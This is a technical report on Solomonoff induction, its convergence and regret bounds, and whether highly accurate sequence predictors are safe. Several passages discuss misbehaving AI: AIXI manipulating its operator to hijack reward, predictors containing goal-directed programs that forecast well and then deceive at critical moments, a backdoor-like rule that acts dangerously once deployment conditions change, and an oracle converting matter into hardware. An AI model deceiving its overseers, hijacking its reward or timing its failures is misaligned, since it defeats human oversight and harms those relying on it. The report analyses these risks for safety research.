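# Solomonoff Induction and the Safety of Highly Accurate Sequence Predictors

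## What Solomonoff induction is and why predictors were thought safe

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols before it. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method considers every pattern that a computer program can produce, gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs, drops those that the data contradict, and averages the forecasts of the rest. No computer can carry it out exactly, so its supporters treat it as a standard for judging real methods. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it settles how to formalise inductive reasoning, which goes from the observed to the unobserved. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is more doubtful, though he notes a revival of interest among researchers who hope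 it will help explain modern deep learning.

Solomonoff induction has also been used to argue that a system could forecast better than any person and still have no reason to harm anyone. Theorems guarantee that its forecasts approach the truth whenever a computable process generates the data, and its definition includes no goal, reward or action. How far this argument holds depends on what the theorems assume about the sequence, the machine and the people who read the forecasts.

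### Programs and the universal prior

We can treat the sequence as a string of 0s and 1s. This loses little generality. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any inductive problem, from tomorrow's weather to the colour of the next raven, can be stated as predicting how a sequence continues. A sequence predictor is then a rule that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability for each possible next bit.

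A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine can imitate any other, given a description of that other machine. Computer scientists call such a machine universal, and a laptop with unlimited memory would be one. In this report, U is a fixed universal machine that reads its program bit by bit from one tape and prints bits on another, possibly forever.

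Solomonoff weighted each program by 2^(−length), with length measured in bits. If every string of bits were a separate program, the weights would add up to infinity, because the 2^n strings of each length n would contribute a total of 1. Requiring the programs to form a prefix-free code, a set of strings in which none is the beginning of another, fixes this. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and their weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8) add up to exactly 1. The strings 0 and 01 do not form one, since a machine that has just read a 0 cannot determine whether the program is over. The weights of a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1, because 2^(−length) is the probability that a run of fair coin flips begins with a given program, and the run can begin with at most one program from the set.

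The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A million bits of alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because the program needs only a loop and the number 500,000, which fits in 19 bits. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near a million. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program that short. Kolmogorov complexity is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, but the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* credits Solomonoff with introducing it earlier, as a side product of his work on induction.

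The universal prior, M, gives every finite string x a weight:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each program is counted only up to the point where U has read just enough of it to print x, so no program counted for a given x is a prefix of another. M(x) is the probability that U, given coin flips as input, prints something that starts with x. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x). This is the share of the weight of all programs whose output starts with x that belongs to those that print b next.

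Rathmanner and Hutter find two old maxims in this construction. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and the sum includes them all. William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest, and the factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) gives shorter programs more weight. The definition also covers random processes. A short instruction makes U copy the rest of its input to the output. If that instruction takes c bits, every string of n bits has a weight of at least 2^(−c−n), which is its probability under fair coin flips, 2^(−n), times the constant 2^(−c).

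### Four programs and the sequence 0101…

A universal machine can run infinitely many programs, so this example uses a simplified one. Suppose that U accepts only the four programs below, whose lengths are invented, and that the true sequence is 0101 repeated forever.

| Output of the program | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Share after seeing 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000… (0 forever) | 2 bits | 1/4 | 55.2% | 0% |
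| 0101… (01 repeated) | 3 bits | 1/8 | 27.6% | 61.5% |
| 0111… (0, then 1 forever) | 4 bits | 1/16 | 13.8% | 30.8% |
| 010111… (0101, then 1 forever) | 6 bits | 1/64 | 3.4% | 7.7% |

All four programs begin with 0, so the first observation doesn't change their weights. The simplest program holds more than half of the weight and prints another 0, so the predictor gives 44.8 percent to a 1 as the second symbol. The second symbol is 1, which eliminates the simplest program. The other three keep their relative weights of 8 to 4 to 1, and the predictor now gives 9/13, or about 69 percent, to a 0 as the third symbol.

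When that 0 comes, the program for 0111… drops out as well. Of the two programs that remain, the shorter has 8 times the weight of the other, because it is three bits shorter and 2^3 is 8. Both output the same fourth symbol, so seeing it doesn't change the ratio. No amount of evidence that fits two programs equally well changes their relative weight, and these two first differ at the fifth symbol.

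Some programs print a few bits and then compute forever without printing more, which makes the probabilities add up to less than they should. Suppose we add a fifth program, 5 bits long, that does this after printing 01. It adds 2/64 to M(01), which rises from 13/64 to 15/64, but adds nothing to M(010) or M(011), which stay at 9/64 and 4/64. The two continuations therefore total 13/64, less than the 15/64 for 01 itself. An assignment of probabilities with such a shortfall is called a semimeasure, and M is one. We can't just exclude the programs that cause the shortfall, because no general procedure can distinguish a program that will never print again from one that is slow. Sterkenburg recounts that Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the framework rigorous around 1970 by allowing semimeasures from the start. In practice, people often rescale the probabilities so that the two continuations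 add up to one, which gives 9/13 and 4/13 again. There are several ways to rescale, and *Announcing AIXI Labs*, a post that sets out the plans of a new safety laboratory, still lists the choice among its open questions.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a predictor's error is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A probability of 1/2 for that symbol gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. In the example with four programs, the predictor's loss is 1.16 bits at the second symbol, 0.53 at the third and 0.17 at the fifth. After that only the true program is left, so the total loss stays at 1.86 bits.

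The total follows from the true program's share of the weight at the start. That share was 8/29, which is the product of the three probabilities, 13/29, 9/13 and 8/9. Sterkenburg gives the general identity that the log losses along a sequence always add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence in advance.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a reward or penalty under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Suppose rain has a 70 percent chance. A forecaster who reports 70 percent has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits, and one who exaggerates to 90 percent has an expected loss of 1.10 bits. Some plausible rules lack this property. For example, a forecaster rewarded in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened would do best on average by reporting 100 percent. The rain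 calculation assumes that the report doesn't affect the chance of rain. This is a safe assumption for weather, but when the report can change the chance of the event, log loss no longer guarantees that honest reporting is best.

### AIXI: the same prior with a search over actions

M predicts but does not choose actions. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the 2011 treatise, extended it into an agent named AIXI, which he and Rathmanner describe as optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making. In each round, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take the actions as input and print the observations and rewards that follow. Each program has weight 2^(−length) as long as it reproduces everything received so far. To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses up to some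 horizon. It computes the weighted average of the total reward for each available action, assuming its later choices will also be optimal, and outputs the action with the highest average.

The formula M(xb)/M(x) involves the past string, a candidate next bit and the lengths of programs. Unlike AIXI's rule, it has no term for what happens after someone reads the output, and it takes no maximum over possible outputs. Suppose an operator delivers reward by pressing a button, and the hypotheses with the most weight model him well enough to show which outputs would trick him into taping the button down. AIXI's rule selects those outputs because they have the highest expected reward, even though nobody asked for deceit.

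*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* calls this outcome reward hijacking and treats it as the default failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems choose actions to collect reward. The paper proposes an agent, BoMAI, that can still learn but maximises only the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. Nothing the agent causes in the outside world can raise its reward before the episode ends. If changing the objective is enough to remove the motive for hijacking, then AIXI's danger came from its search over actions, not from the prior it shares with Solomonoff's predictor.

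Present AI systems do not divide as neatly into predictors and agents. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* describes neural networks trained only on existing data as close to pure predictive models, whose probabilities anyone can read off. Developers then usually train the same networks further with rewards, which turns them into policies for acting.

### The claim of 2011

In 2011, a user named Karl stated the safety argument plainly on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, in the thread *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* He imagined a sequence predictor that approximates Solomonoff induction well and runs in reasonable time, and he called it "not dangerous in itself". He suggested showing it the past publications of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI "Friendly", and having it predict future ones, so that people could read the article in which the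 institute solves that problem.

Karl also sketched how to get there. One would start with a program predictor, which guesses a program's output without running it in full, and use it to find, among all programs below a certain length, the one that would be the most accurate program predictor within a set number of steps. One would then run that program, check its accuracy and repeat. Another user objected that a flawed predictor would evaluate its successors poorly, because nothing in the procedure rewards correcting the predictor's own faults. Karl answered that the predictor need not rate itself as perfect. Its task would be to guess the result of an exhaustive test that was well defined but too long to run.

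Commenters spent much of the thread disputing a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Dreams of Friendliness*, which had attacked the "Oracle AI" strategy of building a superintelligence that answers questions and does not act on its own. One commenter summarized Yudkowsky as saying that such a system needs goals even to decide how to think, since it must plan how to gather knowledge, pick out good answers from a vast number of bad ones and improve its own code. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a box that printed the exact Solomonoff probabilities would not slip patterns into its output to manipulate the operator, whereas AIXI would manipulate people for reward. Another comment compared the case to a chess program, which searches positions on a board and will not attack its opponent however much computing power it has. Its writer said that AIXI was the only rigorously formulated dangerous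 AI that they knew of, that "its close cousin Solomonoff Induction is safe", and that both conclusions were easy.

They are easy for the mathematical object. M is a fixed function from strings to numbers, and its value at x is the same whether or not anyone looks it up. Mathematicians prove that M is accurate, but M does nothing to bring that accuracy about. It settles on correct hypotheses by discarding the ones that the data contradict, and nothing in that process compares actions by how far they would improve the result. The entry *Oracle AI* argues that, because few of the possible beliefs are correct, any method that arrives at the correct ones is an optimisation process with the goal of selecting them. It says that a system with that goal might turn all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone. Applied to M, this argument skips the step from selecting hypotheses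 to choosing actions.

This answer does not automatically apply to a physical machine that approximates M. Such a machine has finite memory and time, so something must decide which programs to try and for how long, and the argument in *Oracle AI* is stronger the more the machine makes those decisions by planning. Karl's own method is to search for whichever program scores best on a test of accuracy, which does not determine how that program works inside. Whether a learned predictor is free of goals therefore depends on the training and the program it produces, rather than on the definition of M.

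Researchers still dispute the point. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think six published arguments fail to show that a sufficiently advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans would put humanity at risk of extinction. One of the arguments comes from Yudkowsky in 2008, and another concerns systems that behave well in training in order to deceive. Cohen and Hutter conclude only that imitating people is probably existentially safe, which is narrower than the 2011 conclusion about prediction in general. Hutter invented AIXI, and the fact that he devotes a separate paper to imitation suggests that the safety of trained predictors does not follow from the formula.

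A machine with no goal could still be dangerous to consult. Predicting a text well enough means producing it, so an accurate machine would write skilled propaganda if asked what a skilled propagandist will write next, and would finish a computer virus if given part of one. Karl's plan to read the institute's future papers depends on the same fact. People also act on the forecasts they ask for, and their actions are part of the world being forecast. When a user named roystgnr pointed out that a forecast can come true because people heard it, the commenter who had defended the box added a note saying that the connotations of their comment had been wrong.

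## A fixed computable sequence: what the convergence theorems prove

In the simplest case, an operator takes a recording made last year, such as rainfall at one weather station, and feeds it to the predictor one bit at a time. The predictor gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. Nobody acts on these probabilities, and they cannot change the rest of the recording. For this setting, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the forecasts of the universal prior M converge to the true probabilities.

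The process that generated the tape, written μ, determines the true probabilities. For a finite string x, μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. The process may be random, like a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, or deterministic, in which case μ gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence. The theorem assumes that μ is computable, meaning some program can calculate μ(x) to any desired accuracy.

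### Dominance

A program for U can simulate μ by starting with instructions that describe μ, then reading fair coin flips from the rest of its tape and using them to draw a sequence with the right probabilities. For the coin with 70 percent heads, the instructions could treat the flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, print a 1 if the number is below 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, and repeat with fresh flips. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest instructions that simulate μ in this way.

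The coin flips behind M(x) begin with the shortest instructions for μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)). If they do, U goes on to print x with probability μ(x). All other programs can only add to M(x), so for every finite string x:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

This property is called dominance. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is tiny for a complicated process, but it doesn't change as x gets longer, and the rest of the proof depends on this. Many predictors lack dominance. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the example of a machine that copies its input to its output. If its input is coin flips, it prints n zeros with probability 2^(−n). A machine that prints only zeros does so with probability 1, so as n grows, the copying machine's probability falls below any fixed positive fraction of the other machine's.

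### From dominance to a bound on errors

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, in base 2, gives:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The left side is the total log loss of M along x. The first term on the right is the total loss of a forecaster who knows μ and reports its probabilities. M's loss therefore exceeds that forecaster's by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is. In the earlier example with four programs, the true program was 3 bits long and the total loss was 1.86 bits, which is within the limit.

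A limit on losses also limits how far M's probabilities can be from the true ones. Suppose that at some step the true probability of a 1 is p and M gives it q. The expected excess loss at that step is

D = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which statisticians call the relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. The expected excess losses of the individual steps add up to the expected total excess, so they add up to at most K(μ).

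Each D is at least (2/ln 2) · (p − q)², which is Pinsker's inequality. Both D and this bound are zero when q = p. As q moves away from p, D grows at the rate |q − p| / (q(1 − q) · ln 2), and the bound grows at the rate 4|q − p| / ln 2. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, D grows at least as fast as the bound. In the earlier example, a forecaster who reported a 90 percent chance of rain when the true chance was 70 percent lost an extra 0.22 bits on average. The inequality guarantees an extra loss of at least about 0.12 bits for an error of that size.

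Adding up all the steps gives Solomonoff's theorem for binary sequences:

expected sum of (p − q)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite limit. If the error exceeded some fixed size infinitely often, the sum would be infinite, so with probability 1 the errors shrink to zero. The probability missing from M as a semimeasure doesn't affect this result, since it can only add to M's loss, which dominance already limits.

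### A process of 1,000 bits

Suppose K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the size of a short program. M can then lose at most 1,000 bits more than the informed forecaster, and the expected sum of the squared errors is at most 347. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of steps with such an error is at most about 34,700, or about a third of one percent of a ten-million-bit tape.

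These limits apply to averages over the tapes that μ might produce, so an unlucky tape can exceed them. But the probability that the number of steps with an error above 0.1 exceeds 347,000, ten times the limit on its average, is at most 10 percent.

The theorem does not determine when these errors occur. An operator also can't tell that learning is finished by counting errors, because the bound depends on K(μ), which no general procedure can compute. Someone who had a program for μ could use its length as an upper limit on K(μ), but would have little need for M because they could predict the sequence with that program.

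### Sequences without randomness

When μ is deterministic, as with the binary digits of π, the argument doesn't involve averages. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. No prefix x of the sequence rules out this program, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K).

Suppose the predictor always guesses that the next symbol will be the one with the higher probability. Whenever it is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so the value of M for the string so far falls by at least half. That value starts at 1 and can't go below 2^(−K), so it can halve at most K times. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which collects many of these results, uses this argument to bound the number of mistakes. For a program of 1,000 bits, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes on an infinite sequence.

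M can give the correct symbol a probability below 90 percent at most about 6,580 times, because it loses at least 0.152 bits each time and its total loss is at most 1,000 bits. For a random process of the same complexity, the limit is 34,700, and it applies to the average number of such forecasts rather than the actual number.

### Fast in total, slow at some steps

The error at step t shrinks irregularly, not at a steady rate such as 1/t, even for a sequence that consists only of 1s. One program that fits the first t − 1 symbols prints 1s up to that point and a 0 at step t. This program has to specify t, so its length is about K(t) bits plus a constant c for the rest of the code. M therefore gives a 0 at step t a probability of at least 2^(−K(t)−c).

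For most numbers, K(t) is at least roughly log₂ t, so this doubt is no larger than about 1/t. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose U can compute 2^1000 from a 40-bit program. Then the doubt at step t = 2^1000 is at least 2^(−40−c), while 1/t is 2^(−1000).

The same holds for any other rate that a program can compute. Given a number k, a program can find the first step at which the proposed rate has dropped below 2^(−k). The program's only input is k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits to write even in a simple prefix-free code. At that step, the probability M assigns to a wrong next symbol is therefore at least a constant times 1/k², which for large k is far more than 2^(−k). M thus approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function, a result Leike's thesis includes in a remark titled "Converging Fast and Slow".

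This is compatible with the limit on the total because the slow steps are rare. The programs that print single numbers form a prefix-free code, so the values 2^(−K(t)) for all t add up to at most 1. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) similarly claims strong bounds on total and future errors but only weak bounds on the error at a given moment.

### Mistakes and other losses

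People often use a forecast to make a choice, such as whether to carry an umbrella, and care about the consequences of choosing badly. Hutter extended Solomonoff's result to such cases. A loss function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of choice and outcome. At each step the user makes the choice with the lowest expected loss according to M. Hutter's extension concerns how much more loss this user incurs than one who uses μ itself.

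The simplest loss function charges 1 for naming the wrong symbol and 0 for naming the right one. On a random sequence even the informed forecaster makes mistakes. If E is its expected number of mistakes so far, the bound in Leike's thesis on the expected number of extra mistakes from using M comes to about

1.39 · K(μ) + 2.35 · √(K(μ) · E)

With K(μ) at 1,000 bits and E at 10,000, the limit is about 8,800 extra mistakes, nearly as many as E. When E reaches 100 million, the limit is about 746,000, or 0.75% of E. The number of extra mistakes may keep growing, but their share of the total becomes negligible. Many of these results also hold for any loss between 0 and 1.

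The square root matters only when the two symbols are almost equally likely. Leike proves that if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least ε, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most K(μ) · ln 2 / ε. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, ε is 0.2. If describing μ takes 1,000 bits, the bound is then about 3,470 expected extra mistakes in total.

Counting mistakes is a coarser test than log loss. Leike gives the example of two forecasters predicting a coin that shows a 1 a third of the time. One gives 1 a probability of 1/3 and the other gives it 1/4. Both always predict 0, so they make the same mistakes, although the second has the wrong probability. A predictor with a good record on one kind of decision can therefore still have wrong probabilities, which could mislead someone who uses them for a different decision.

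### Agreement about the whole future

The results so far concern the next symbol, but many questions are about the more distant future, such as whether the station will ever record a month without rain. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem, known as merging of opinions, that covers all such questions. After t symbols, M and μ each give a probability to every event that can be defined on the infinite future of the sequence. With probability 1, the largest gap between their probabilities over all these events shrinks to zero as t grows. The theorem requires that M give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ, and dominance guarantees this.

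A predictor can get the next symbol right without reaching this kind of agreement. After n symbols, of which s were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to the next symbol being 1. Suppose we record a 1 for every black raven, and the first 1,000 ravens are all black. The rule assigns probability 1001/1002 to the next raven being black, but only 1/2 to the next 1,001 all being black. It assigns probability zero to all ravens forever being black, no matter how many black ravens we have seen.

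Under M, by contrast, the share of the weight held by programs that print 1s forever approaches 100 percent as the run of 1s gets longer. Each new symbol can eliminate programs but never bring any back, so M(111…1) can only fall. It approaches the combined weight of the programs that print 1s forever, because every other program is eventually eliminated. Rathmanner and Hutter count the ability to confirm general statements such as "every symbol is 1" among the main advantages of Solomonoff's method over earlier ones.

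The merging theorem, however, gives no bound on how many symbols it takes before M and μ agree about the distant future, and an observer who sees only M's probabilities can't tell whether they agree yet. The theorem also covers only events that the sequence itself records.

### Regret: a bound without a true process

The inequality M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) holds because U can simulate μ. It makes no difference whether μ generated the data. We can therefore replace μ with any computable predictor ν and get

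−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν)

for every finite string x. The amount by which one predictor's total loss exceeds another's is called its regret. M's regret against ν is at most K(ν) bits on every sequence, including one that an adversary chose.

Sterkenburg explains that the regret bound appeals to philosophers because its assumption is much more plausible than the convergence theorem's. The convergence theorem assumes that nature generates its sequences by a computable process, which is hard to evaluate, while the regret bound assumes that people can build only computable predictors. However, the regret bound guarantees M's performance only relative to those predictors, so if they all do badly on a sequence, M may do badly too. Even when some predictor converges on the right answers, the bound limits only M's total extra loss and does not guarantee that M converges as well.

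A relative guarantee can be weak. For any predictor, Leike describes a sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which the predictor gave the lower probability. On the sequence built against M, guessing the symbol M rates likelier fails at every step, and M's log loss is at least one bit per step. A forecaster that always says 50 percent loses exactly one bit per step. Because M's total loss can exceed that forecaster's by at most a constant, M's probabilities must converge to 50 percent.

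M looks much worse if we count mistakes. It is never right on this sequence, while one of the two simplest guessers, "always 0" and "always 1", is right at least half the time. The regret bound therefore fails for mistakes, although it holds for log loss, which rewards hedging. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the sequence is not computable. Producing it requires the exact values of M, which no program can compute.

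The regret bound also helps with some ordinary processes that aren't computable. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number whose digits no program can print. M includes no exact description of this coin, but it includes coins whose chances are fractions as close to that number as we like. Each extra binary digit of precision adds a one-time term of about one bit to the regret bound and cuts the approximate coin's excess loss per flip to about a quarter, so M's average excess loss per flip goes to zero. Leike shows that M's forecasts become accurate except on a vanishing fraction of steps. But M doesn't merge with the true distribution, because the long-run frequency of heads equals exactly this number with true probability 1, and M assigns that event probability 0 however many flips it sees.

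### What a rival already knows

A regret bound of K(ν) bits can be too loose to be useful. A one-gigabyte weather model, for example, has about 8 billion bits of code and data. On a tape of a million bits, a regret bound of 8 billion bits is useless, because M's total loss is never much more than a million bits.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) gives a bound that counts only the part of a rival's code that is relevant to the data. The paper adds an extra tape, q, to the universal machine. The tape holds everything the predictor's user already has, which could include a copy of the World Wide Web. The universal prior on this machine favours programs that are short when they can read q. The paper defines the information that a rival's code p shares with the data x as the number of bits by which the universal predictor's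 loss on x would fall if the predictor could read p as well as q.

They prove that the universal predictor's regret against the rival is at most this shared information, plus a constant that depends only on the machine. If the universal predictor were given the rival's code, it could simulate the rival and so would do at least about as well. The rival's advantage therefore can't be much more than what the universal predictor would gain from having the code.

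Suppose that most of the weather model's gigabyte consists of graphics, file handling and records of other continents, and that reading the whole gigabyte would save the universal predictor 5,000 bits on this tape. The regret is then at most about 5,000 bits, compared with the old limit of 8 billion. Ebtekar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a rival that contains infinitely many random bits. Its description is infinitely long, so the old bound gives no finite limit on the regret, but the random bits share almost no information with the data.

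A rival could still win by a wide margin if its code contained the tape. But the paper proves that when a short program starts from q, even with access to random numbers, the code of the predictor it generates shares, on average, no more information with x than the program's length plus a constant. If people and their computers are computable processes, as the paper assumes, a team that starts from the same data has no reliable way to do much better than the universal predictor.

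This strengthens the case for treating Solomonoff induction as a standard for predictors that start with a lot of background knowledge, as modern AI systems do, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. The authors write that they cannot be sure the universal predictor will do well, only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better. They also prove a version of the older result, in which a computable process generates the data and the complexity of that process given q bounds the expected excess loss. They consider this version weaker because a person's knowledge limits which predictors they can build, but not how complicated the world is. However, only the older kind of result gives someone deciding whether to trust a forecast any assurance about its accuracy.

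Predictions also depend on how the predictor receives its past data. If a run of 0s is part of the sequence, the probability of a 1 goes to zero as the run gets longer. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if the run is on the background tape and the predictor starts afresh, the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive level, however long the run. Starting afresh for each episode gives each one its own regret bound, but multiplies the limit on total regret by the number of episodes.

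Young considers a related case, in which the predictor learns from a collection of texts in no particular order, as language models do. Joining the texts into one sequence can add information that wasn't in them, for instance if someone sorts them first. Young's version of Solomonoff induction instead uses a weighted mixture of many universal priors and updates the weights after each complete text. The complexity of the process that generated the texts bounds the predictor's total excess error over the collection, so the average excess error per text goes to zero as the collection grows.

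### Assumptions of the convergence theorem

1. The process μ is computable. Without this, U can't simulate μ and the first inequality has no finite K(μ). The regret bounds don't need the assumption, but they only compare M with other predictors.

2. The predictions do not affect the data. The proof treats μ as fixed before the first forecast, with probabilities that depend only on the earlier symbols. The regret bounds hold even for a sequence that reacts to M's forecasts, but they then score the rival on that same sequence, although the rival's own forecasts might have led to a different one.

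3. The predictor observes every outcome. M eliminates a wrong program only when a symbol contradicts it, so a question whose answer never arrives on the tape teaches it nothing. Leike finds the same limit in agents, which can learn how well their own behaviour works but generally not what would have followed from actions they never take. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version that matters for safety. Suppose that some condition holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once people start to use it. Training examples of safe answers then fit the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe while the condition holds, and dangerous otherwise" equally well.

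## One wrong prediction at a critical moment: what an error bound allows

The convergence theorem limits the sum of M's errors over a whole sequence, but it doesn't limit when they occur or how much harm each one does. We would also need to know the timing and harm of the errors to conclude that M is safe.

Suppose again that a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence without any randomness, so that M can lose at most 1,000 bits in total. M could lose about that much through a thousand forecasts that each gave the actual symbol a probability of 50 percent, a hundred that each gave it about one chance in a thousand, or a single forecast that gave it a probability of about 2^(−1000). Over ten million steps, the average loss in each case is about 0.0001 bits per step. A low average is enough for someone who makes many small decisions, but someone who makes one very large decision needs a limit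 on the error at that step.

Measuring harm instead of log loss still doesn't rule out disasters. Hutter's extension of the theorem covers losses between 0 and 1, so we can assign a loss of 1 to a disaster and a millionth to an ordinary mistake. If a user with perfect forecasts would lose nothing, someone who uses M loses at most about 1.39 · K(μ), or 1,390 for this sequence. This bound allows 1.39 billion ordinary mistakes or 1,390 disasters.

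### A deviation written into the program

M is badly wrong at a step only if programs that predict the wrong symbol there hold much of the weight. Suppose a rival program copies the true one up to step T and then prints the opposite symbol. The instructions for the switch, including the number T, make it 20 bits longer than the true program, so it has 2^(−20) times the weight. Both programs fit everything before T, so this ratio doesn't change. If no other program matters, M gives the wrong symbol a probability of about one in a million at step T. The true symbol then permanently eliminates the rival.

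Picking out one step among a million takes roughly 20 bits, but some steps have shorter descriptions. If 10 bits are enough to describe the switch, M assigns it a probability of about one in a thousand at that step. At most 1,024 steps can have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, because the weights of a prefix-free code add up to at most 1. These steps may well include critical moments, since "the first time that anyone does this" is a short description.

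Cole Wyeth discusses such moments in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), a post about Paul Christiano's claim that the universal prior lets outsiders manipulate its forecasts. Wyeth notes that pivotal moments have low complexity and must therefore become rare as the sequence goes on, so M should eventually learn that nobody will intervene. But complexity grows very slowly, and Wyeth thinks the remaining uncertainty could affect decisions for many years, particularly around important moments.

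Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argues that the doubt need not shrink over time. If the outsiders run simulations of the predictor's world, they can stop each one some time after intervening in it and start another with a later intervention. The merging theorem implies that this strategy can't keep the doubt constant forever on a computable sequence, but it doesn't limit how long the doubt lasts.

### A shorter rival that fails late

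Solomonoff induction penalises a deviation only if it makes the program longer, and sometimes the program that goes wrong is the shorter one. In the Gregorian calendar, every fourth year is a leap year, except years divisible by 100 but not by 400. Suppose a tape starting in 1901 has a 1 for each leap year and a 0 for each non-leap year. The shorter rule "every fourth year" fits this tape for 199 years, because 2000 is divisible by 400, and first fails in 2100.

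The simple rule needs no instructions for the exceptions, so suppose its program is 10 bits shorter than the true rule's. The simple rule then has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the true one, and this ratio holds through 2099 because the two rules make the same predictions until then. M therefore gives a probability of 99.9 percent that 2100 is a leap year. When the 0 arrives, M incurs a log loss of about 10 bits and the simple rule is eliminated.

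The arithmetic is the same for a true program of 1,000 bits and a rival of 990. M makes one confident error at step T, which uses 1 percent of the total error the bound allows. The number of correct forecasts before T makes no difference, so an operator who has watched ten million of them has no more warning than one who has watched 199. The table gives the result for rivals of other lengths, assuming that only the rival and the true program have appreciable weight.

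| Rival's length compared with the truth | Probability M gives the wrong symbol at T | Loss at T | Share of a 1,000-bit allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | about 1 in a million | about 0.000001 bits | negligible |
| the same | 50% | 1 bit | 0.1% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 10 bits | 1% |
| 100 bits shorter | all but about 1 in 10^30 | 100 bits | 10% |

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu considers the objection that a predictor that is correct for N bits and then turns harmful must be more complicated than one that never turns harmful. Xu replies that the switch need not be an instruction in the program. The program might simulate beings who decide for their own reasons to predict well at first and mislead later, in which case the switch adds no length. The leap-year rule is a harmless example of an error that needs no instruction. Xu's reply removes the 20-bit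 penalty, but M is confidently wrong only if the whole program, including its simulated beings, is shorter than the program for the true sequence, and the reply doesn't by itself show that.

A change in the source of the data can produce the same kind of error on a larger scale. Suppose the first million symbols come from one source and the rest from another. A 600-bit program predicts the first source perfectly, and the 1,000-bit true program predicts both. M may lose 600 bits while it learns the first source, predict almost perfectly until the millionth symbol, and then lose another 400 bits. *From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks, and this bound also holds for data unlike the training data. A bound on total error remains valid after the source changes, but it allows a late burst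 of errors.

### An exchange about error bounds

Two users debated in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* whether a bound on total error is enough. One defended a version of Solomonoff induction that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of a fixed length N that run within a time limit, and it gives them all equal weight. Simpler behavior still gets more weight in total, because if a program needs only k bits and ignores the rest of its input, 2^(N−k) of the 2^N strings behave identically and together hold a 2^(−k) share of the weight. M's regret bound therefore also applies to this version, but only in comparison with programs in the set. *Proof idea*, a self-described early-stage sketch, would use bounded induction of this kind to connect Solomonoff's theory with a theory of how neural networks learn.

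The critic pointed out that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes too much computation. The search might instead settle on another, more efficient induction algorithm. The defender accepted this, since the aim was only a computable predictor that works well. The critic then asked how anyone would know that the program found by the search generalised well, made no forecasts that influenced their own outcomes and had no goals.

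The defender answered, "Because we have the prediction error bounds." The critic replied that the bounds rule out none of those problems, because a program with goals "can wait as long as it wants to make a false prediction", or it can make false predictions about actions that people are unlikely to choose. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds exclude such programs. The defender restated the bound as a limit on the predictor's total error over all time. The critic already knew this, and answered that programs with goals also predict very well on average, so they stay well below the limit and can choose when to be wrong.

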